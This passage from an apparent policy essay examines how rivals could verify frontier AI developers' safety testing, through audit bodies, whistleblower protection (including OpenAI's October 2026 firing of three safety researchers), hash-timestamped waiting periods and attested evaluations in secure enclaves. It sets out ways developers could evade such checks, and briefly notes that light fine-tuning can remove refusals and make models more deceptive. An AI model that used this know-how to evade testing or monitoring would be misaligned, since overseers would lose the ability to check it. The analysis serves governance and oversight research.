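Control of the board is harder to settle. Members that held most of the seats could set a weak minimum that all of them already met, or an expensive one that kept smaller competitors out. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want a waiting period for people who move between audit work and industry. The Carnegie report illustrates how often people move.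 Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California office that receives developers' filings, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The body would also need some power over its members. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes common measurement standards, a way to tell others about failed checks and a duty to fix the problems. FINRA can expel a broker, which stops it from doing most business with the public, but an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its model.

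### Whether rivals may agree on release dates

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models until 1 June, they would be limiting what they sell, and a court might condemn the agreement without considering whether the delay improved safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous.

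A 1969 case bears more directly on timing. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, partly by coordinating when they would introduce them. The companies settled without a trial. They were accused of delaying a safety improvement rather than a risky product, as AI developers would be, but both kinds of agreement involve competitors deciding together when customers get something new.

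A common testing standard is easier to defend under antitrust law than a common release date. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against the harm to competition, and a 2004 federal statute confirms this approach for standards organisations, though it doesn't protect the companies that take part in them. The body could require 20 business days of evaluation on the final checkpoint and leave each company to choose its own release date. Its staff would keep planned dates secret and publish only the length of each testing period, after the release, so that members couldn't use the body to coordinate launches.

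Even an agreed minimum testing period delays every release a little, and a small developer could sue, claiming that its larger competitors had designed the standard to exclude it. The companies' legal risk would be much lower if a legislature or regulator set the minimum, because a company that delays a release to comply with the law has made no agreement with its rivals. None of the disclosure rules in California, New York or the EU code sets such a minimum. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would sue, but a favourable answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or European regulators.

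## Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

An auditor working from records can miss a test that managers dropped before anyone wrote it into the plan, but the people who wanted to run that test will remember it. Staff also know the original schedule, who moved the launch date and which objections managers overruled. A company can leave all of this out of its system card. The anonymous testers of 2025 supplied this kind of detail.

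Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the New York Times reported the exchange and House Democrats raised it in a letter to OpenAI. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of those Democrats, Greg Casar, without mentioning the warnings. In late October, OpenAI reported that its new monitors, in a replay of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that the two employees' concern was justified.

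### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation and on alignment evaluations. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. People in jobs like these would probably know if OpenAI cut its testing, but none has said they were fired for reporting such a cut.

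OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", a conclusion it reached after what it called a thorough investigation (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a research leader praised the three in an internal memo and also denied retaliation. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group.

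OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. That setting would worry a security team because nobody can check later what the messages contained, but it is also an ordinary privacy feature that many people use. OpenAI had a particular reason to fear leaks. The firings followed the arrest of one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

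Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so internal policies "were being developed in real time", and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. They also say that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, in discussion with board members and executives, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

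Wang's case, by contrast, involved an executive's email, which she could access for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to The Information. Korbak also wrote on X that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

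Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have passed on something he shouldn't have. OpenAI could also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose work had become inconvenient. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, which rules this broke and whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct in others to judge. OpenAI has not published any of this, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's question about which policies it meant. Employers in California can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so the details may never come out unless somebody sues.

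Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack in August. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI then fired METR's main contact at the company.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also wanted Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four assessors that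 OpenAI signed up in November.

The effect on other staff could last longer. An employee who doesn't know what the three dismissed employees did wrong can stay safe only by avoiding outsiders altogether. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's memo agreed with the letter's recommendations. Published rules would help even if OpenAI was right about all three, because staff would know which conversations were safe.

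### Protection when nobody has broken a law

In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

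Shortened testing is often a serious problem without being a clear violation. Suppose a company plans four weeks of biology tests, but its managers stop them after two to meet a launch date. The company promised only "appropriate" testing in its published framework, and its system card includes no dates. A tester who objects to the cut may therefore have no violation to report.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

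The biology tester would struggle to meet either condition. The company kept its vague promise, and a missing test can leave a danger undiscovered but isn't evidence of one. The tester would have a much stronger case if the company had falsely claimed in its system card that the tests ran for four weeks, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Publishing exact claims about testing also gives a company's staff more protection when they contradict those claims.

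SB 53 does not protect someone who takes the same information to METR, a newspaper or a competitor. It would not cover contacts like those between the OpenAI researchers and outside safety groups, whatever they discussed. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. It gives people immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

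SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to people who do qualify. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

European law is more favourable to the biology tester. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art, so stopping an evaluation halfway might be a violation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to the AI Act since 2 August 2026, also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. To be protected, the tester needs only reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. The directive also protects contractors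 and former staff. The AI Office has run an encrypted, anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The code of practice goes slightly further, treating the absence of retaliation for reporting systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy company culture, even if the report alleges no violation.

But much of the testing at American developers happens in California. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but if they were dismissed for doing so, an American court would normally decide the dispute and would probably not apply the Directive.

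The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report to regulators or Congress. It covers violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The biology tester would again have to argue that not knowing is itself a danger.

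Legislators could solve most of this with a small change that protects any report that a company departed from its written test plan without recording why. The tester would then need to know only what the plan required and what happened, and would not have to prove a catastrophic risk.

Even a protected report may never reach a rival. The AI Office and the attorney general receive reports in confidence. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports made under SB 53, but it will be anonymous and aggregated. OpenAI could not learn from it that someone at Anthropic had complained about a particular release. A rival would benefit only if the officials investigated and announced their findings.

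### The chance that somebody speaks up

Suppose that n people know about a cut in testing, and each has the same chance q of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 30 people know that a company has shortened its testing and each has a 3% chance of speaking up, the chance of detection is about 60%. That is well above the 40% needed for deterrence in the earlier $1 billion example, so the risk of exposure would deter the company even if nearly all its staff were willing to keep quiet.

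The result depends heavily on people deciding separately, but fear affects everyone at once. If a public firing lowers each person's chance of reporting from 3% to 1%, the chance of detection falls to 26%, and the company again has a reason to cheat. For the chance of detection to stay at 40%, each of the 30 people must have at least a 1.7% chance of reporting.

Shared fear lowers detection even if the average willingness to speak stays the same. If staff at half of all companies feel safe and each have a 6% chance of speaking up, while staff at the other half are too frightened to speak, the average is still 3%, but detection drops from 60% to 42%. The companies where nobody speaks may well also be the ones most likely to cut their tests.

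Loyalty has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Testers who have worked together for years will probably discuss a problem before any of them reports it. If the 30 people belong to five close teams that each decide as one, there are only five independent decisions, and the chance of detection falls to 14%. A company could get the same result by telling only five people about the cut, but that would be hard because anybody who expected to run a test will notice that it was dropped.

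More witnesses can even make a report less likely. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, everybody wants the problem reported but would prefer that someone else take the risk. Each of n witnesses gains b if anyone reports, and anyone who reports loses c. Witnesses are undecided between speaking and staying silent when the chance that nobody else speaks equals c/b. The chance that nobody speaks is then (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is half of b, the chance of a report is 75% with two witnesses but only 51% with 30.

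Speaking out can also become less risky once a colleague has talked to a journalist or a regulator. Eight people had talked to the Financial Times by the time it published its story about o3. So the 60% figure is best treated as an illustration. Nobody has measured q at an AI company, and q presumably changed at OpenAI in October.

Financial rewards could make employees more likely to report shortened testing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. Under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million, the same share would be at most $300,000, which is little compensation for an AI researcher who might never work at a leading company again. An adequate reward would have to come from a separate fund or a much larger fine.

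### False and malicious reports

Some reports will be wrong, for example because a tester didn't know that another team had taken over the missing test or that a faster automated version had replaced it. Others will be malicious. An employee might want revenge for a bad review, or a competitor might encourage a false story to delay a launch. A developer with a clause like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also be too ready to believe a report that gave it grounds to lower its own safeguards.

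False reports do more damage when real cuts are rare. Suppose a company cuts its testing in 2% of releases, and staff report a real cut 60% of the time. Suppose also that 30 people each have a 0.1% chance of making a false report about any other release, so about 3% of those releases attract one. Fewer than a third of the releases that attract a report would then involve a real cut, and a rival that relaxed its own testing after every report would usually be reacting to a false one.

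Waiting for a second, independent report would raise the share of true alarms to about 92%. But it would lower the chance of catching a real cut from 60% to 23%, too low to deter the company in the $1 billion example. Two people may also have heard the same false rumour, in which case the second report adds no evidence.

Checking a single report is the better way to act on it. A useful report names the test, the checkpoint, the planned dates and the manager who approved the change. An auditor can compare these details with the logs without learning who supplied them, as long as enough people knew them. The auditor can go straight to the named test instead of opening logs at random, and can clear an honest company within days, before a rival reacts.

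This works best if staff can talk to the auditor without the company finding out. Apollo's terms at OpenAI don't allow this for unapproved employees. Companies could let staff report skipped tests while still forbidding them to share model designs. People who knowingly lie should lose protection, and the EU's Directive requires member states to penalise them. Honest mistakes still need protection because few testers can see enough of a company's work to be certain.

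### Whistleblowers in another country

These laws offer little reassurance to a rival state, because the government that enforces them may be helping to hide the shortened testing. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes among six largely independent approaches that states could use to verify an AI agreement. Three rely on AI chips or devices attached to them, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and intelligence gathering.

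An international programme has to protect engineers from their home government as well as from their employer. Each state could agree to exempt reports about the treaty from its secrecy laws and to tell its AI staff how to file them. An international body would receive the reports through a channel that no member state could read or block. It would also need to arrange asylum for engineers and their families, and enough money to make up for the loss of a career.

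Past cases show why an exemption on paper would not be enough. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, even though it was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him and put him on trial for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. Being abroad doesn't guarantee safety either. After Mordechai Vanunu described Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986, Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

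A government that expects whistleblowers can choose loyal staff, monitor their relatives and divide the work so that few people know whether the tests were complete. If five people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of them reports is about 2.5%.

A state that offers whistleblowers asylum and money could use those offers to recruit spies, since an engineer who flees with proof of skipped tests probably also knows how the model works. The home government would then have an excuse to treat every whistleblower as a spy. It could also send a false defector to discredit the programme or to provoke an inspection that finds nothing. The international body could reduce the risk of spying by accepting only evidence about testing and refusing model designs, but it could not stop a defector from talking to the host country's intelligence service later.

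The absence of whistleblower reports is weak evidence that a state is complying. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival skipped the agreed tests. If a whistleblower programme would detect this 60% of the time and no report arrives, the government can lower its estimate to about 9%. If the programme would detect it only 2.5% of the time, the estimate falls only to 19.6%. A specific report could still justify a closer look at a particular laboratory, if the agreement gave inspectors the right to go there.

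## Waiting periods counted from a filed model fingerprint

Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers can help establish how much testing a company did, but they need records or witnesses that the company may control. A simpler rule would set a minimum number of days between filing a finished model's fingerprint and first using the model, so a rival could check compliance mainly from two dates. In November 2026, a writer using the name annawang proposed such a rule on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post.

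The proposal limits use by the developer's own staff but does not restrict public release. It addresses the dangers of internal use that Apollo described, which METR had already raised in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

### How the rule would work

The rule in annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) has four steps.

1. A legislature sets a waiting period of X calendar days. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90.
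2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training. To start the clock on one of them, it computes the file's hash and sends the hash to an auditor.
3. For the next X days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After X days, staff can use it for other work.

X might have to rise because more capable models have problems that take longer to find. Some problems appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when a model works on one task for a long time.

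The developer can keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next round of training as well but saw two drawbacks. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would delay their training. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause and could apply them all at once when it ended.

A family of models comes under the rule once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. Models below a minimum capability are exempt, so that harmless models don't have to wait. Suppose the last model to finish its wait scored 60 on an agreed scale, above the minimum, and "substantially" means 5 points. New versions that score 62 and 64 are exempt, but one that scores 66 has to wait. The developer can't avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, because the comparison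 is always with the last model to finish its wait.

A developer that says its model is exempt and later finds that it isn't would face a penalty. But a developer that tests its model lightly may never find out, so it would be safer for the auditor to run the capability test.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, a harmful model might already be causing damage when the developer finishes a patched model that could counter it. A legislative or standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission by a deadline. Rivals would want to know how often the auditor granted these permissions, because a developer with a lenient auditor could call many things an emergency.

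### What a dated hash proves

If everybody trusts the auditor, its record of the filing date is enough. If not, the developer can get a trusted timestamp. It sends only the hash, not the weights, to a timestamping service, which adds the current time, signs the hash and time together with a secret key and returns the result as a receipt. Anyone can use the service's public key to check that the receipt is genuine.

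A dishonest service could backdate a receipt, so some services also publish a record that nobody can rewrite. In 1995 Surety, a company that grew out of research by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, began printing a weekly hash in the New York Times. The hash depended on every document that customers had stamped that week. Adding a document later would have changed the hash, so it would no longer have matched the newspaper copies in libraries.

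Suppose a developer has a receipt for a hash, dated 1 March, and an auditor later computes the same hash from a file of weights. The file must have existed by 1 March, because nobody can compute the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer therefore can't start the waiting period before it has the model. It also can't substitute a different model afterward, because no computer could feasibly find a second file with the same hash.

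The model file could be older than the receipt for its hash. A developer could finish a model in January, let its staff use it secretly for two months and file the hash on 1 March, and the receipt wouldn't reveal the earlier use. The receipt also doesn't show whether anyone used the model during the waiting period or tested it at all. Access logs or an embedded evaluator could provide some evidence of this.

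Computing a fingerprint takes so little time that a developer could file new ones constantly. A computer that processes a gigabyte per second can hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If the developer filed a new checkpoint's fingerprint every day under a 10-day waiting period, its staff could always use a checkpoint filed ten days earlier, even if testers had examined only a few of the checkpoints. The auditor could prevent this by requiring test results for each checkpoint before staff use it.

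A hash of the weights also leaves out the rest of the system, such as the model's standing instructions, its tools and the classifiers that screen requests. Changing any of these can change what users can do with the model. *Safety Cases We Can Check* (Tang, 2026) compares AI models with operating systems, where each component normally has its own hash. An AI developer could similarly file a hash for each part of its system.

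### Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14

Nineteen days after annawang's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a waiting period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for AI legislation. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, from going faster than people can follow.

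Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of competitive pressure on AI companies. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Fourteen days include only ten working days, half the time the EU code gives as an example for evaluators.

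The two proposals would need different checks. Under Amodei's rule, staff could use a new model to draft contracts but not to improve training code, so an auditor would have to look at the work to tell the difference. Under annawang's rule, almost any use outside the testing teams would be a violation, and a log of who connected to the model might be enough to reveal it, although a tester could still have the model write training code and call it a test.

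*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much Amodei's rule would slow AI progress. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gould and Bostock used a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed the arrival of superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

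The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because the rule applies to one new model after another. But they are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing AI development. During each wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly weaker.

A member of the AI Futures Project reported results for earlier milestones as well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median estimates:

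| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

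These figures broadly match Gould and Bostock's, but they come from the same group's modelling, so they aren't independent confirmation. Lifland said the uncertainty was high. The estimate for the longer wait assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he called generous. The group also expects very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

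The simulations give a rough idea of what a developer could gain by cheating. If a 60-day wait delays an honest developer by about four months, a competitor that secretly ignored it might gain a lead of up to four months. With a 14-day wait, the lead would be closer to five weeks. A longer wait allows more testing, but it also makes cheating more tempting and so requires better detection. The simulations measure only the delay in capability, not how much testing developers would do with the time or how much safer their models would be.

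Another way to slow research is to cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged such a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would probably be harder for a rival to check, because that requires a breakdown of the company's computing. The check that Anthropic dropped during METR's study was of this breakdown.

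### From internal use to public release

The same method could cover public release. A developer would file the hash of the model it planned to sell and wait X days before selling it. Since everyone sees the release date, a rival would need only the filing date, which the developer could show by publishing its timestamp receipt on the day of release.

This would work best for models with downloadable weights, because anyone could compute the hash of the weights file and compare it with the receipt. An American official could check a DeepSeek model this way without China's help, as long as both sides trusted the timestamping service.

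Customers of a closed model send it questions over the internet and never see the file. As Tang points out, outsiders can't confirm that the system an inspector examined is the one they are using. An auditor would have to compute the hash on the developer's servers and confirm that those servers were using that file to answer customers.

The waiting period for release could follow the EU code's example of 20 business days, which is 28 calendar days if there are no holidays. METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before its release on 7 August. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, this was apparently the longest documented access period among recent models, so a 20-business-day rule would make one of the longest recorded periods the minimum. METR spent three weeks on its evaluation and shared preliminary results on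 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to respond before release.

A wait that applied only to release could make some risks worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release without also delaying development and internal use. The developer could use the model during the wait to build a stronger one, while outsiders knew less and less about the developer's models. Blocking both internal use and release for a period that starts on the filing date would avoid this.

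Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor. Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model, it shouldn't trust that model to build the next one.

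Under Patel's rule, everyone would know when the waiting period began. But each week of testing before release would also delay the model's use in research by a week, which would give developers a new reason to cut that testing. The rule would need a separate minimum wait before release. With 28 days before release and 90 after it, a developer could start using a model to build its successor 118 days after filing the model's hash.

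### Which checkpoint starts the clock

Suppose a developer files checkpoint A on 1 March, continues training, then files the resulting checkpoint B on 20 March and releases it on 1 April. The wait was 31 days counting from A but only 12 counting from B. If the law requires 20 days, the developer complied if the count starts at A, but should have waited until 9 April if it starts at B.

Counting from A would let a developer file a half-trained model to start the waiting period, then release a different model nobody had tested. Counting from B would discourage repairs. The developer could release A on 21 March if it had no problems. But if testers found a flaw in A on 18 March and B was the repaired version, the release would be delayed to 9 April, so the developer might be tempted to leave the flaw unrepaired.

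A compromise is to count the time spent on A if B is substantially the same model, but also require a shorter wait for B. If this second wait were 7 days, the developer would use it to repeat the quicker tests and could release B from 27 March. If B were a substantially different model, the full 20 days would apply.

The hashes can't show whether A and B are substantially the same. Measuring how far the weights have moved isn't much better, because a little further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, while compressing a model can change most of its weights and hardly affect its behaviour.

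A law could instead limit the training between the two checkpoints. For instance, it could allow up to 1% of the computing already used on the model and forbid further training on hacking or biology. An auditor could check this against the training records, but the company keeps those records. Even a small amount of well-chosen training can also make a model more dangerous.

Giving both checkpoints the same tests comes closest to measuring what matters, but it takes many attempts. If two identical models each make 100 attempts at a set of tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each attempt, their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points over 40% of the time. With 800 attempts each, that falls to about 5% of the time. The tests must also cover bad behaviour and safeguards, since B could be no more capable than A and still be more deceptive.

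It makes sense to treat B as a new model unless the developer can show otherwise, because the developer has both files and chose to continue training. In 2025 OpenAI defended its testing of earlier checkpoints by saying they were nearly identical to the final models. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to give an auditor both files, or at least both sets of test results, before counting the time spent on the earlier checkpoint.

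### Waiting without testing

The main objection to a waiting period is that it can pass without any testing. A developer could file a model's hash, leave the model untested for 20 days, and release it on time. The filing and release dates would both be correct, but nobody would have learned whether the model was dangerous.

The best reply is that a date is much easier to check than the amount of testing, and a fixed wait removes much of the reward for cutting tests. In the earlier example where getting caught costs $1 billion, releasing early was profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded 40%. If the developer has to wait anyway, skipping the tests saves only the cost of the tests. If that cost is $5 million, a chance of detection above 0.5% would make skipping them unprofitable.

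This is too optimistic if the developer fears what the tests might find. A bad result could delay the release well beyond 20 days or require expensive safeguards, as OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability did. If the developer expects such problems to cost it another $95 million on average, skipping the tests is worth $100 million, and the chance of detection must exceed 10%. That is still much lower than 40%, but a date alone gives no chance of detecting skipped tests.

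A shared waiting period would still reassure rivals somewhat, as a published rule on government testing would. It would reassure them more if an auditor confirmed that the developer had used the time for testing. The developer could record the filed hash in the log of every test, and the auditor could check for a complete set of logs with that hash. A dishonest developer could copy the hash into invented logs, so the auditor would also need proof that the tests ran on the weights that match the hash.

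## Proving that a given test was run on a given model

To rule out invented test logs, the processor that runs the test can compute the hash of the weights it used and sign the hash together with the result. The signature is good evidence only if the developer can neither forge it nor interfere with the test. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to guarantee this.

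### How the protected area works

A trusted execution environment encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

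As the environment starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software and signs the list. This signed statement is called an attestation. Before sending any secrets, an outsider checks that the hashes match those of the software they expect, which they can compute by building that software from its published source code. The outsider also sends a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

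Two parties who distrust each other can share such an environment. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that reads both balances, reports only which is larger and then erases everything. In an AI test, the developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the questions, and the program reports a score. The chip's manufacturer and the company running the computer would generally have to work together to cheat either party.

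### The three steps of an attestable audit

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this idea into a procedure for safety tests.

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large for the protected hardware, the developer loads it into an environment that makes a compressed copy. The environment signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
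2. **Run the audit.** The developer sends the encrypted weights to a fresh environment, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test. Both go into a public log.
3. **Serve the audited model.** The developer loads the model into another protected environment to answer customers. This environment checks the hash against the audit record and shuts down if they differ. Each customer receives a signed statement along with the answer, linking it to the audited model and its result.

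With the third step, a rival could buy ordinary access to the model and confirm that it was running on the tested weights. But the developer would have to serve its customers from protected hardware, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test there.

The design has six security goals:

- *Model verifiability*: the signed result includes hashes of the weights and the model's code, so a developer can't test one model and claim the result for another.
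- *Audit verifiability*: the result also identifies an approved version of the test, so nobody can quietly substitute an easier one.
- *Confidentiality*: the auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions and so can't train the model on them.
- *Transparency*: the environment's software, the instructions for building it and all the hashes are public.
- *Statelessness*: each session starts with empty memory, so nothing from one user's prompts remains for the next.
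- *Output verifiability*: customers can check that each answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues assume that an attacker might intercept messages or have physical access to the computer, but they exclude attacks that only stop the system from working. This exclusion matters for shortened testing because a developer that dislikes how a test is going may want to switch it off.

### The 2025 prototype

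The prototype used Amazon's protected environments, which run on ordinary processors without the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI models normally use. Schnabl and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke offensive replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside the protected environment and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

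| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the protected environment made it only about 10% slower, but doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Most of the slowness came from running without a GPU. At Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the protected environment cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches the processor without protection.

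At 1.84 tokens per second, a typical 38-token summary takes about 20 seconds, which is tolerable. If every token took as long and cost as much as in the prototype, one of the UK AI Security Institute's 50-million-token hacking runs would take more than ten months and cost about $2,900.

The compressed model also scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the uncompressed one, partly because of the compression and partly because it could take in less text at once. A test for dangerous abilities run on a compressed copy might therefore miss something that the full model can do. The signed statement from the preparation step proves where the copy came from, but not that it is equally capable.

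### Google's test in 2026

Newer GPUs have protected environments of their own. In 2024, staff from OpenMined (a non-profit that builds privacy software), Anthropic and the British institute tried one on an Nvidia H100 chip. In place of their real secrets, they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session, and that the participants spent the rest agreeing on the test and approving it.

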